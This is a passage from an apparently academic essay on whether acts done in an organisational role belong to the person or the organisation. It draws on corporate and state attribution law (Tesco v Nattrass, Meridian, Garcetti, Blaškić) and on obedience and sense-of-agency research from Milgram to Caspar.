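Courts have to decide who pays a fine, so unlike philosophers they can't leave open whether a refusal letter is the officer's act, the bank's or both. Judges have therefore had to say when an employee's act or knowledge counts as the organisation's, and their answers depend on why the question is being asked.

### A packet of washing powder

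In September 1969 Thomas Coane, a pensioner, went to a Tesco supermarket in Northwich to buy a packet of Radiant washing powder. A poster in the window offered it for 2s. 11d. He could find only packets marked with the usual price of 3s. 11d., so he paid that and complained to an inspector. The evening before, an assistant had noticed that the reduced-price packs had run out. She filled the shelf with ordinary ones and didn't tell the store manager, Mr Clement. Clement was responsible for making sure the right packs were on sale, but that morning he wrote "All special offers O.K." in his record book without checking the shelf.

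Magistrates fined Tesco £25 under the Trade Descriptions Act 1968, which made it an offence for a shop to seem to offer goods for less than it charged. Tesco had a defence if it could prove that the offence was due to "another person" and that it had taken all reasonable care. The magistrates thought Tesco had been careful, but that Clement, the shop's manager, was not another person. On appeal, the Divisional Court decided that he was another person, but that Tesco had delegated its duty of care to him, so his carelessness was Tesco's.

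In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords rejected the idea that Tesco had delegated its duty, and ruled in Tesco's favour. Lord Reid began from the fact that a company has no mind or hands of its own and has to use people's. He said that a director who makes a decision within his proper sphere "is acting as the company" rather than for it, and that if the director's mind is guilty, so is the company. Lord Reid's director therefore has no separate person to speak for, unlike Hobbes's representative, who speaks in somebody else's name.

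Lord Reid thought that normally only the board, the managing director and perhaps a few other senior people can act as the company. Clement had about sixty staff, and the prosecution's barrister told the Lords that Clement was king in his own shop. But he had to follow instructions from a branch inspector, an area controller, a regional director and the board, and Lord Morris, another of the judges, called him "a cog in the machine". Lord Reid said that having some discretion made no difference. Clement would have counted as the company only if the board had given him part of its own job and left him to do it independently.

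By this test the loan officer doesn't act as the bank, even when the rules don't cover the case and she has to judge the aunt's accounts herself. Her letter is still the bank's refusal, but if she commits a crime while writing it, the bank isn't automatically guilty of that crime.

Less than six weeks after the judgment, an MP complained in the House of Commons that nobody had expected the Act to let a large firm escape by blaming a manager (Hansard, 1971). The minister replied that the decision hadn't significantly affected the protection the Act gave. Lord Reid had already considered whether the result was unfair to small shopkeepers and thought it wasn't, because Clement was the small shopkeeper's equivalent and prosecutors could have charged him. This is a fair answer about Clement, but the result for Tesco is odd, because the more layers of management a company puts between its board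 and its shops, the fewer mistakes the law treats as the company's own.

### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

Lord Denning had earlier compared a company to a human body, with directors and managers as its brain and other staff as its hands. Walker (2015), in *Metaphor and Metaphysics in Company Law*, says the House of Lords disapproved of this comparison in the Tesco case. Lord Reid, at least, seems to have accepted it, though, and objected only to stretching it to cover every employee who does brain work. But Walker is surely right that the comparison doesn't help much, and a later case against Tesco shows why.

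A Tesco shop sold an 18-rated video to a boy of fourteen. The company had a defence if it neither knew nor had reasonable grounds to believe that he was under eighteen. In 1993 the Divisional Court held that the relevant knowledge was that of the young woman at the till. On the brain-and-hands view, Tesco should have won easily, because no director had ever seen the boy, but a large chain could then hardly ever have broken this law. So a till attendant's knowledge counted as Tesco's for this purpose, even though the man who ran a whole shop had not counted as Tesco for another.

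Lord Hoffmann explained how both results could be right in the Privy Council's *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995). Koo and Ng, two investment managers at Meridian, a Hong Kong firm, misused money under its management to help buy 49 per cent of a New Zealand company. New Zealand law required anyone with a large shareholding to give notice as soon as they knew they had it. Meridian gave no notice, and its board and managing director knew nothing about the purchase.

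Lord Hoffmann held that Meridian knew because Koo knew, whether or not Koo was the firm's "directing mind". The law was meant to make large shareholders identify themselves quickly. If only the board's knowledge had counted, a firm could have avoided the duty by letting its staff buy shares and not asking about them. A court should therefore decide whose act or knowledge must count for a rule to achieve its purpose. Lord Hoffmann added that this approach can also protect a company. A company that authorises a man to drive a lorry isn't necessarily guilty of manslaughter if he kills someone by driving recklessly.

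Lord Hoffmann also said that there is no "company as such" about which we could ask what it really did or knew, only rules for attributing acts and knowledge to it. This is close to Ludwig's view that only people act, although he based it on statutes rather than grammar. It is a weak argument against Pettit, however, because a judge may not need the idea of a group agent even if such agents exist.

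Even on the same facts, whether a court treats a director's knowledge as the company's can depend on the purpose of the claim. Walker describes some businessmen who bought the Olympia exhibition halls in London and formed a company to take them over, concealing a profit of £20,000. When the company failed, its liquidator sued one of them, Mr Gluckstein, who argued that the company had known about the profit because he and his friends knew. The House of Lords rejected this argument in 1900. Accepting it would have let anyone who robbed his own company defend himself by saying that the company knew. If an outsider had sued the company over the same dealings, a court might well have treated the men's knowledge as the company's. In a 2015 case about directors who had defrauded their own company, Lord Neuberger said in the UK Supreme Court that whether to attribute a director's state of mind to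 a company is an open question, to be answered for each particular claim.

English criminal courts were slower to follow *Meridian*. Mr Steer managed waste disposal for a paper company, St Regis. When the company was prosecuted, the trial judge relied on Lord Hoffmann and treated Steer's state of mind as the company's. In 2011 the Court of Appeal returned to Lord Reid's test and overturned the company's conviction.

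### The senior manager rule

Lord Reid's test made large companies very hard to convict of crimes that require intent or dishonesty, because their directors seldom commit the dishonest act themselves. *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (Horder, 2025) describes the Act as Parliament's first significant change to the judges' principles. Under section 196, *Attributing criminal liability for economic crimes to certain bodies*, if a senior manager commits an economic crime such as fraud or bribery while acting within her actual or apparent authority, the organisation "is also guilty". A senior manager is anyone, whatever her job title, who plays a significant role in managing the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to manage them.

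According to a guide that the law firm Pinsent Masons wrote before the 2023 rule was replaced, prosecutors had not yet used the Act against any company. On 29 June 2026, section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* replaced the rule with one that covers every criminal offence, not just economic ones. Lord Reid's test remains a separate way of convicting a company, according to a lawyers' note on Mondaq.

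The new rule is very broad. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) warns that companies can be liable even when they are the victims of their manager's crime, and that good procedures are no defence. *Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, written while the rule was still before Parliament, gives the example of a senior manager whose directors tell her to close a deal at a hotel by one o'clock. She can get there in time only by speeding on the motorway, so she speeds. The company then appears to have committed a speeding offence too.

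Neither Act would clearly have changed the result for Clement. He ran one of several hundred shops, which is hardly a substantial part of Tesco's activities. The loan officer isn't a senior manager either, but the person in charge of all the bank's lending probably is.

### What the officer still answers for

Both Acts make the organisation guilty as well as the manager. Under these rules the organisation commits the offence only because she has committed it, so proving that she had done nothing criminal would have cleared the organisation too. The 1968 Act that Tesco faced worked in the other direction. If the company committed an offence, a director who had connived at it or let it happen through neglect was guilty "as well as the body corporate".

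The same is true of fraud in the civil courts. In *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping Corporation* (2002), a managing director, Mr Mehra, had helped put a false date on shipping documents so that a bank would pay his company. The Court of Appeal thought he wasn't personally liable, because he had made the false statement on the company's behalf. The House of Lords disagreed. Lord Hoffmann said nobody can escape liability for his own fraud by announcing that he is committing it for someone else.

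Contracts are different. If the loan officer approves a loan and the bank then refuses to pay out, the baker can sue the bank but not normally the officer, even though she signed the letter. He agreed to deal with the bank, and she never promised him her own money. People who give careless advice on an organisation's behalf are sometimes personally liable. In *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), a couple relied on a company's over-optimistic forecasts, opened a health food shop and lost money. They sued the managing director, whose experience had gone into the forecasts. He wasn't liable, because he had not personally taken on responsibility towards them.

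Whether the officer is personally liable depends on the kind of claim. She is liable for her own crimes and frauds, but usually not for the bank's contracts, and she is liable for bad advice only if she has taken personal responsibility for it. None of these results depends on whether she reasons differently at work than at home.

### The prosecutor's memo

US courts have had to decide whether someone who speaks in an official role can also speak as a private citizen. The First Amendment to the Constitution restricts the government's power to punish people for what they say. Before 2006, the Supreme Court had extended some of this protection to government employees who speak as citizens on matters of public concern.

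Richard Ceballos was a supervising prosecutor in Los Angeles County. In 2000 a defence lawyer told him that the police had obtained a search warrant with an inaccurate sworn statement, and Ceballos went to look at the place it described. He thought the "long driveway" in the statement was a separate road, and he doubted that its surface could have shown the tyre tracks the police said they had followed. He wrote a memo recommending that his office drop the case, but the office went ahead with it. Ceballos said that his superiors then punished him by giving him a lesser job, moving him to another courthouse and denying him a promotion.

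Ceballos lost five to four in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that public employees who make statements as part of their official duties are "not speaking as citizens for First Amendment purposes". The office paid Ceballos to write memos like this one, so it could judge the memo as any employer judges work. Kennedy also worried that judges would otherwise have to supervise the everyday management of government offices.

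The dissenting judges objected that someone can speak as an employee and as a citizen at once. Justice John Paul Stevens cited a teacher whom the Court had protected in 1979 after she complained to her principal about racial discrimination. He thought it made no sense for her rights to depend on whether complaining was part of her job. Justice David Souter pointed out that the new rule protects a teacher who objects to a school's hiring policy but not a personnel officer who makes the same objection. The officer has no protection because hiring is her job, though that also makes her the person most likely to understand the subject.

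The dissent seems to describe Ceballos correctly. He was doing his job when he wrote the memo, and he may also have cared, as any citizen might, whether the police had misled a judge. Kennedy didn't need to deny this, because his words "for First Amendment purposes" limit the ruling to the question of who may discipline an employee for his work. On that question, the majority's worry about judges running government offices is serious.

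The Court returned to the distinction in *Lane v. Franks* (2014). Edward Lane, who ran a state training programme, found that a politician on its payroll was doing no work. He later testified against her, and then lost his job. The Court held unanimously that he had testified as a citizen, even though he knew the facts only from his work, because a witness's duty to tell the court the truth is separate from any duty to his employer.

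### States and the people who act for them

The question matters more when the organisation is a state. In 1997 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was preparing to try Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, for war crimes. A judge had ordered Croatia, and its defence minister by name, to hand over documents, and had threatened penalties if they disobeyed. Croatia objected, and the tribunal's Appeals Chamber ruled that the tribunal could issue a binding order to the state but not to the minister. The chamber called officials "mere instruments of a State" and said that their official acts could be attributed only to the state. It left Croatia to decide who kept its papers and who should produce them.

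Half a century earlier, the Nuremberg tribunal had said something that sounds like the opposite. Lawyers for the Nazi leaders argued that international law applies to states, and that someone who carries out an act of state is not personally responsible for it. In its judgment of 1946 the tribunal replied that crimes against international law "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". It added that the law could be enforced only by punishing the individuals who commit them. (Whether orders from above excuse a person is a separate matter.)

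The tribunal also argued that a state can't protect its officials when they commit acts that international law forbids, because the state has no authority to commit those acts and so can't pass any on. This argument has the same form as Hobbes's view that an actor is covered only within the limits of a valid commission.

The two rulings are easier to reconcile than the quotations suggest. The Blaškić judges made an exception for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide, and said that those responsible cannot claim immunity even if they acted in an official capacity. Without that exception, they could hardly have let the trial of a general continue. The Nuremberg tribunal judged organisations as well as individuals, and declared the SS and the Gestapo criminal. The phrases "only to the state" in Blaškić and "not by abstract entities" at Nuremberg are both too strong as general theories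 of who acts.

In 2003 the Yugoslav tribunal had to say more about the first of these phrases, when lawyers for another general, Radislav Krstić, wanted to compel officials to give evidence about what they had seen and heard in their work. The Appeals Chamber allowed this in principle, and read the earlier ruling as being about documents. The distinction makes sense because a ministry's files stay there when the minister leaves, so his successor can hand them over, but nobody else can hand over what the minister remembers.

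The rules on state responsibility also allow an act to be attributed to both the state and the person who carried it out. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts that drafts and clarifies international law, completed its articles on the subject in 2001. Under them, what an official does in that capacity counts as the state's act even if she exceeds her authority or disobeys instructions. Hobbes would have attributed such an act to her alone. If a policeman tortures a prisoner, this rule makes it harder for the government to disown him by pointing out that torture is against regulations. Another article preserves individual responsibility, so the policeman can also be guilty of a crime.

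### Immunity from foreign courts

A court may accept that an official committed a crime and still be unable to try her. In 2000 a Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant for the Congo's serving foreign minister, Abdulaye Yerodia. Two years later the International Court of Justice held that the warrant violated his immunity, but it also said that immunity from a court and criminal responsibility are separate, and Yerodia's own country could still have put him on trial.

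The International Law Commission has worked on the immunity of state officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction since 2007, and adopted a complete set of draft articles on first reading in 2022. The articles distinguish two kinds of immunity. Serving heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have personal immunity, which covers everything they do, including private acts, but ends when they leave their posts. Other officials have immunity only for official acts, and they keep it after they leave. Under draft article 7, this second kind doesn't apply to genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture or enforced disappearance.

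Most of the disagreement has been over that article. The Commission usually decides by consensus, but it put the exceptions to a vote in 2017, and eight members voted against them. It began a second reading of the whole draft in 2024. Governments still disagree widely. In October 2026 Maxim Musikhin, head of the Russian foreign ministry's legal department, said that Russia wanted to preserve officials' immunity without exceptions, according to *Лишение должностных лиц иммунитета недопустимо* (2026), by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ.

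There has, however, been pressure to restrict immunity before international courts, which the draft articles don't cover. *Rethinking Personal Immunities before International Courts* (Uribe Bustamante, 2026) discusses a 2024 resolution in which the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly called for a special tribunal on Russian aggression against Ukraine and stated that even personal immunities should not apply there.

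### What a rule of attribution can show

Judges and legislators routinely attribute the same conduct to both an organisation and a person, so the law gives little support to the argument that the bank's refusal can't also be the officer's act. When they attribute conduct only to the organisation, they usually have a practical reason. In *Blaškić*, for example, the judges wanted to leave Croatia in charge of its own ministries. The baker can't sue the loan officer for the bank's money because she never promised him any of her own.

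Treating a person's act as the company's would sometimes give an absurd account of what happened. The paper on the 2025 Bill gives the example of a senior manager who already has a husband but marries a business rival, perhaps with the board's approval, to bring two firms together. Read literally, the new rule seems to make her company guilty of bigamy, although the company isn't married to anyone. The paper calls identifying a company with its officers a "convenient legal fiction", which seems right at least in this case.

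Immunity can also be unconnected to anything a person does in a role. Legal 500's *State And Diplomatic Immunity* (2026) describes a Kenyan case about a road accident involving a Swedish diplomat's spouse. The journey was private and had nothing to do with the diplomat's work, but the court held that the spouse was immune as a member of a diplomat's household. That immunity does not imply that the journey was an act of the Swedish state.

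These rules are even weaker evidence about whether an organisation has a mind. Under the 2026 Act, a court first has to find a senior manager who committed the offence, with whatever intention or knowledge the offence requires. But in Pettit's most interesting cases, a group reaches a judgment that none of its members holds. If a company's decisions were dishonest when taken together, but no manager was dishonest, the senior manager rule would not apply. This doesn't show that Pettit is wrong, because Parliament may only have wanted something prosecutors could prove, and a manager's emails are easier to produce than evidence of a collective intention.

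Parliament has tried a different approach to deaths. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes someone's death and falls far below what could reasonably be expected. Failings by senior management must have played a substantial part, but prosecutors don't have to show that any one manager was guilty of manslaughter. The fault may lie in how the organisation's parts fit together, which seems to give more support to the view that organisations act in their own right. But the jury only has to compare the organisation's arrangements with those of a reasonably careful one, which doesn't require deciding whether the organisation believed or intended anything.

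## Whether people think and choose differently in role

A court can decide who pays a fine without finding out what the loan officer was thinking when she refused the baker. Psychologists have tried to find out what people think in such cases, though mostly through experiments using electric shocks and coins rather than loans.

The views described so far imply different things about how people choose in role. If Pettit is right that a single person decides whether to act for herself or for the bank, her role may give her extra reasons to refuse, but she should still feel that she is the one refusing. She should also notice when the bank's reasons clash with her own. If she is fragmented in Rovane's sense, she may choose by different values at the bank and feel no need to reconcile them with her values at home. If she is the sum of her roles, as Rosemont thinks, her other roles should always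 influence how she acts in any one of them, so being a shopkeeper's daughter should affect her decisions about shops.

Many people hold the simpler view that a strong enough role takes over the person in it. If so, people in role should feel less that their actions are their own, or should choose by values they don't otherwise hold. Experimenters have tested for the first effect by ordering volunteers to hurt someone, and for the second by reminding bankers where they work.

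### Milgram's volunteers

In 1961 the psychologist Stanley Milgram began advertising in New Haven for people to take part in a study of memory at Yale University. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes a version with 40 men, among them postal clerks, salesmen, engineers and labourers. Each man drew lots with another apparent volunteer to decide who would be the "teacher" and who the "learner", but Milgram had rigged the draw so that the learner was always an accountant working for him.

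The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room. The teacher tested him on pairs of words and pressed a switch to give him a shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time, as the rules required. There were 30 switches, from 15 volts to 450, with labels that ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and then "XXX". No current reached the learner, but the teacher had felt a real shock of 45 volts beforehand. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and after 315 he was silent.

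If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prompts in order. He asked the man to continue, then told him that the experiment required it, then that it was absolutely essential, and finally that he had no other choice. He ended the session if the man still refused.

Milgram asked fourteen psychology students how many people in a hundred would go on to 450 volts, and their average guess was about one. In fact 26 of the 40 men did, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. But the men sweated, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and fourteen of them had fits of nervous laughter.

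In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) had 70 men and women repeat a later version of Milgram's experiment, in which the learner also shouts. He stopped them at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out, because 79 per cent of Milgram's volunteers who passed that point had continued to the highest voltage. According to Time's *Replicating Milgram*, 70 per cent of Burger's volunteers were willing to continue, compared with 83 per cent of Milgram's, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

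In a 1974 book, Milgram explained his results by saying that people can function in two ways. When someone acts on his own, his conscience checks what he does. When he joins a hierarchy, he can shift into what Milgram called the agentic state, in which he sees himself as carrying out another person's wishes. He then feels responsible to the person in charge but not for what that person tells him to do. He still has a conscience, but it now applies to how well he does his job. Milgram thought this was a real change in the person, although he couldn't say what happened in the brain.

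This comes close to the view that a role takes people over. But the volunteers' situation differs somewhat from the loan officer's, because they had their role for about an hour with a man in a grey coat in the room, while she has had hers for ten years and writes the letter with nobody watching.

### Moving the learner and the experimenter

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, and the proportion who obeyed varied enormously. The table shows some of them.

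| What happened in this version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The learner, in the next room, didn't cry out | 26 of 40 |
| The learner shouted from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| The learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| The teacher had to hold the learner's hand on a shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The experimenter left and the teacher went on alone | 9 of 40 |
| Two other teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
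| Another teacher pressed the switches | 37 of 40 |
| The teacher chose the strength of the shocks | 1 of 40 |
| The learner was the teacher's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |

*Meta-Milgram* (Nick Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of Milgram's obedience experiment, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants, 43.6 per cent went to the 450-volt maximum, so most refused at some point.

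When teachers could choose the strength of the shocks, only one chose the maximum. This supports Milgram on one point, that the men didn't want to hurt the learner and being a "teacher" didn't make them want to, but they did it when somebody directed them to.

The versions that moved the learner are harder for Milgram to explain. If a man in the agentic state has stopped judging what he is told to do, it shouldn't matter much where the learner sits. Milgram answered that the state is often only partial, like a light doze from which a loud enough noise can wake a person. This is plausible, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because anyone who obeyed can be said to have been in the state and anyone who stopped can be said to have woken from it. The theory needs some other sign of who was in the state.

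Feeling less responsible could be such a sign. Milgram asked volunteers afterwards to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, defend the agentic state but report that the answers don't fit it very well. People who had disobeyed held themselves mainly responsible, while those who had obeyed to the end assigned only slightly more responsibility to the experimenter than to themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski point out that the men may have felt differently while they were pressing the switches. That's possible, but the obedient men mostly didn't blame the experimenter afterwards, even though they had every reason to after doing something dreadful on his instructions.

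### Following because one believes in it

The main rival to Milgram's explanation is engaged followership. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher (2012) argue that people who do harm for an authority generally know what they are doing and think it worthwhile. Milgram's volunteers could identify with the experimenter and his science, or with the learner as an ordinary person like themselves. Most felt some pull from both, and they went on as long as the science mattered more to them. After Milgram thanked the volunteers for their contribution, one replied that he was happy "to have been of service".

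Haslam and Reicher argue that people don't automatically conform to the roles they are given. In the Stanford Prison Experiment of the early 1970s, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners. Some guards became so abusive that he stopped the experiment after six days, and he concluded that their brutality came naturally from wearing the uniform. But he had told the guards how to make prisoners feel powerless, and not all of them were brutal. When Haslam and Reicher ran a mock prison without giving the guards such guidance, the men acted as guards or prisoners only when they identified with their group, and the prisoners used their solidarity to overturn the guards' authority.

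The best-known evidence for engaged followership comes from the fourth prompt, "You have no other choice", which is the only one of the four that is plainly an order. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) note in *Shock Treatment* that nearly everyone who heard it in Milgram's sessions refused to go on. Several replied that they did have a choice. If people blindly followed orders, they ought to have continued when they heard this prompt.

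For the same paper, the researchers restaged the experiment with fourteen professional actors. Each had developed a character with a film director, but knew only that the character had volunteered for a psychology study. All fourteen went to at least 195 volts, and the average was about 300. Nine of the ten who heard the fourth prompt stopped immediately. Those who said afterwards that they had identified more with the experimenter than with the learner tended to have gone further (a correlation of 0.56). This is fairly weak evidence, because there were so few people and all of them were in character. Stopping for the learner's sake may also have made people feel closer to him.

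A simpler explanation for the fourth prompt's failure is that anyone who heard it had already resisted three others. Haslam, Reicher and Birney avoided this problem in *Nothing by mere authority* by giving different prompts to different people in a much milder task. They found that appeals to science worked better than orders. Grzyb and Dolinski object to evidence of this kind because participants harm nobody and face no real dilemma.

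They also have their own explanation of the fourth prompt. A polite request from someone in charge can amount to a command, they say, so people in the agentic state would naturally obey the first three prompts. The fourth made participants angry because it broke a promise that they could leave whenever they liked. This explanation fits Grzyb and Dolinski's own experiment, in which participants heard the promise several times, better than it fits Milgram's. His 1963 paper mentions only a promise that the men could keep their $4.50 whatever happened after they arrived.

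The point about polite requests seems right, however. *Obedience without orders* describes one of Milgram's volunteers who completed the experiment without receiving any direct orders, and argues that obedience doesn't require them. Similarly, nobody at the bank has ordered the loan officer to turn down this baker, and she would find it odd if anyone did.

Engaged followership has problems too. Haslam and Reicher asked social psychologists to estimate how far volunteers would identify with the experimenter and with the learner in each version of the experiment. Grzyb and Dolinski point out that in the version where the learner complains about his heart, the psychologists expected volunteers to identify more with the learner, yet 26 of 40 people obeyed to the end. The theory could still hold if it claims only that obedience falls as identification shifts towards the learner, which it did across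 the versions. Another study they mention is a more serious problem, because people obeyed just as often when they thought they were helping with a commercial marketing test, and it is hard to believe that they all identified with marketing.

Grzyb and Dolinski's experiment changed the role itself. They told 40 people only to test a learner, as Milgram had, while another 40 first spent about eight minutes teaching him the material. The session ended at the tenth switch, 150 volts. Four of the testers refused to go that far, compared with nine of those who had taught him. The difference could easily be due to chance, and their Bayesian analysis of the number of refusals favoured no difference. But those who had taught the learner needed more frequent prompting from the experimenter. So there is some sign that people hesitate more when their role has given them a connection with the person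 they are hurting.

### What the recordings show

*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 of Milgram's sessions, using tapes kept at Yale. For each wrong answer, the teacher had to complete a five-step shock sequence: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. None of the people who went to 450 volts completed every sequence properly. On average, they left out or spoiled at least one step in 48.4 per cent of their sequences. Most often, they read out the next question while the learner was screaming, so that he couldn't have heard it.

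These findings fit neither theory well. People who cared about the science should have noticed that a memory test is worthless if the learner can't hear the questions. People in Milgram's agentic state are supposed to take pride in doing the task well, but these people pressed the switch every time and did the rest of the job badly. They seem more like people trying to get to the end of something horrible. We can't tell from the tapes whether they were anxious, forgetful or trying to drown out the screams.

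Kaposi and Sumeghy also found that people who eventually refused had made mistakes in 30.6 per cent of sequences while they were still obeying, a lower rate than among people who obeyed to the end. They take this to mean that those who refused were better at following the protocol. But mistakes became more common in both groups as the learner's protests grew louder, and those who refused left before the later stages, which may explain some of the difference.

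Other recordings show that obedient people weren't passive. *Analysis of audio recordings sheds new light on Stanley Milgram’s famous obedience experiment* (Dolan, 2016) describes a study of 117 participants in which both the obedient and the defiant resisted the experimenter. Haslam, Reicher and Millard mention that people resisted by, among other things, stressing the right answer as they read it out, keeping the shocks as short as possible and begging the experimenter to check on the learner.

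It is also unclear how many participants believed the shocks were real. The men in Milgram's 1963 paper rated the painfulness of the last shocks at more than 13 on a 14-point scale, on average. But a later analysis reached a different conclusion, according to Jarrett's (2017) *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous*. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments casts doubts on his claims* reports that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter. If we trust what participants said they believed, the role didn't stop them from caring about the learner. But those who went to 450 volts had a reason to say afterwards that they had known the shocks were fake.

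### Orders and the sense of agency

All these studies depend on what people did or what they said about it. In 2016 the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and colleagues tried to measure something that people would find harder to fake. They were interested in the sense of agency, which is the feeling of being the author of one's actions and their effects. Their method works roughly like this:

1. A volunteer presses a key and hears a tone a fraction of a second later.
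2. She estimates how long the gap was, in thousandths of a second.
3. Earlier experiments had found that people judge the gap to be shorter when they move a finger deliberately than when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes it twitch. Psychologists call this shortening intentional binding.
4. The researchers therefore treat a longer estimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

Suppose the tone comes 500 milliseconds after the key press. A woman might judge the gap to be 400 milliseconds when she chose to press the key and 450 when someone told her to. The longer estimate would count as a weaker sense of agency, even if she had no idea that her estimates differed.

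In the 2016 experiments, pairs of volunteers took turns to harm each other for a small profit, by pressing a key that gave the other a painful shock or took some of her money. Sometimes the volunteer at the key was free to choose, and sometimes the experimenter stood over her and told her what to do. When volunteers were following orders, they gave longer estimates of the delay between pressing the key and hearing a tone, and their brains responded less strongly to the tone. Hachette Learning's *The agentic state*, written for school students, treats the result as the biological evidence that Milgram's theory had lacked.

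*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) tested whether the person who gives an order gains the sense of agency that the person following it loses. Volunteers took turns as commander, agent and victim of a shock. The agents again had a weaker sense of agency when they were following instructions. Hobbes thought that whoever authorises an act is its author, but on this measure the commanders also had a weaker sense of agency when they gave orders than when they acted themselves.

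The team later compared soldiers with civilians in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020) and found that the difference between free choice and orders varied by group. Civilian students showed the usual drop under orders. Junior cadets had a weak sense of agency even when they could choose freely, while more senior cadets, who were training to be officers, had a stronger one. Because the study compared different people at one time instead of following the same people through their careers, it can't show whether low rank weakens the sense of agency or training for command restores it. The senior cadets may already have had a stronger sense of agency when they joined.

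Orders don't affect everyone equally. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (2021) looks for a basis in the brain for what its subtitle calls a "preserved sense of agency" under coercion.

Psychologists disagree about whether intentional binding measures agency. In 2012 Marc Buehner reported that people also judge the gap between a key press and its result to be shorter when they watch a machine press the key, provided they think the key press causes the result. In 2019 Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to show people a hand pressing a button while their own hands stayed still. The shortening was as large as when people pressed the button themselves. Both results suggest that the shortening comes from seeing one thing cause another, whoever or whatever acts.

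This is a serious objection to treating any single estimate as a measure of someone's sense of agency. It doesn't fully explain Caspar's results, though, because the key caused the tone whether or not the volunteer was following orders. Being told what to do must have lengthened the estimates somehow. It may have weakened the volunteers' feeling of authorship, but volunteers who don't have to choose a key may also just pay less attention to what it does. An experimenter could separate these explanations by having a computer pick the key at random, which would remove the choice without putting anyone in charge.

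Caspar's *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021) reports that people who obey orders to give real shocks also feel less responsibility, guilt and empathy with the victim's pain. This makes it more likely that their experience does change. The paper also reports that only 27 of the roughly 800 volunteers she had tested disobeyed, 21 of them for the victim's sake. Those who obeyed may have thought that little was at stake, since in many of these experiments the victim had agreed to the shocks and would get a turn at giving them.

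### Bankers and coin tosses

Alain Cohn and colleagues (2014) studied people whose job was much more like the loan officer's. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and asked half of them about their work and the other half about their leisure, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, which nobody could check. They knew which side would win them money on each toss, and they could make up to $200 in total.

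*Many faces of bankers' identity* (Vranka and Houdek, 2015) reports that employees who had answered questions about leisure claimed to have won 51.6 per cent of their tosses, close to the result expected from honest people. Those who had answered questions about banking claimed to have won 58.2 per cent. If half of all the tosses really lost, the second group reported about one losing toss in six as a win, and the first group about one in thirty. Cohn and colleagues found no similar effect when they reminded people in other industries of their jobs, and concluded that the culture of banking weakens honesty.

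The difference is less striking per person. Out of ten tosses, the average banker reported about 5.8 wins after thinking about work and 5.2 after thinking about leisure. It is also impossible to tell from the figures which bankers cheated, because an honest person will sometimes win eight tosses out of ten.

Vranka and Houdek doubt that the experiment isolates the effect of professional identity. Questions about working in a bank may make people think of money, which could affect their honesty whatever their job was. The questions may also remind people of the public's low opinion of bankers, and some who feel that others expect them to cheat may do so. On either explanation, the questions change what people choose, but not by making them adopt the values of a role.

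Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with more than 700 bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. Reminding them of their profession didn't make them significantly less honest. The first result may have been a fluke, or the first bank may have had an unusually bad culture. The banks that agreed to take part in Rahwan's study may also have been unusually respectable. We therefore can't say that being a banker makes people dishonest. At most, working for one particular bank may do so, which is roughly what we should expect if people learn how to fill a role from their colleagues.

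### Why a second agent would be hard to detect

One person can have different things on her mind at different times, and act differently as a result. People swear more in front of their friends than their grandmothers, for example. A man who drives home worrying about his daughter may arrive with hardly any sense of having driven, but nobody concludes that someone else was driving. So even if the most striking results are all correct, and people under orders feel less that their actions are their own, and some bankers cheat more when they think about the bank, it wouldn't follow that someone else was acting.

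On Rovane's account, separate agents have separate commitments to being consistent, so an experiment would have to look at how people respond to contradictions. MacIntyre's electricity executives, who gave different answers as executives and as parents without seeming to notice, are closer to the evidence she needs than any laboratory subjects. But someone who hasn't noticed a contradiction may be a single agent who is not paying attention. A better test would be to show an executive both of his answers. If he was embarrassed and tried to decide which one he really believed, he would be treating both as his own. If he saw nothing to resolve, because one answer belonged to the company and the other to him, that would be some evidence of separate agents. Even then, he might only have been reporting the company's position, as a spokesperson does.

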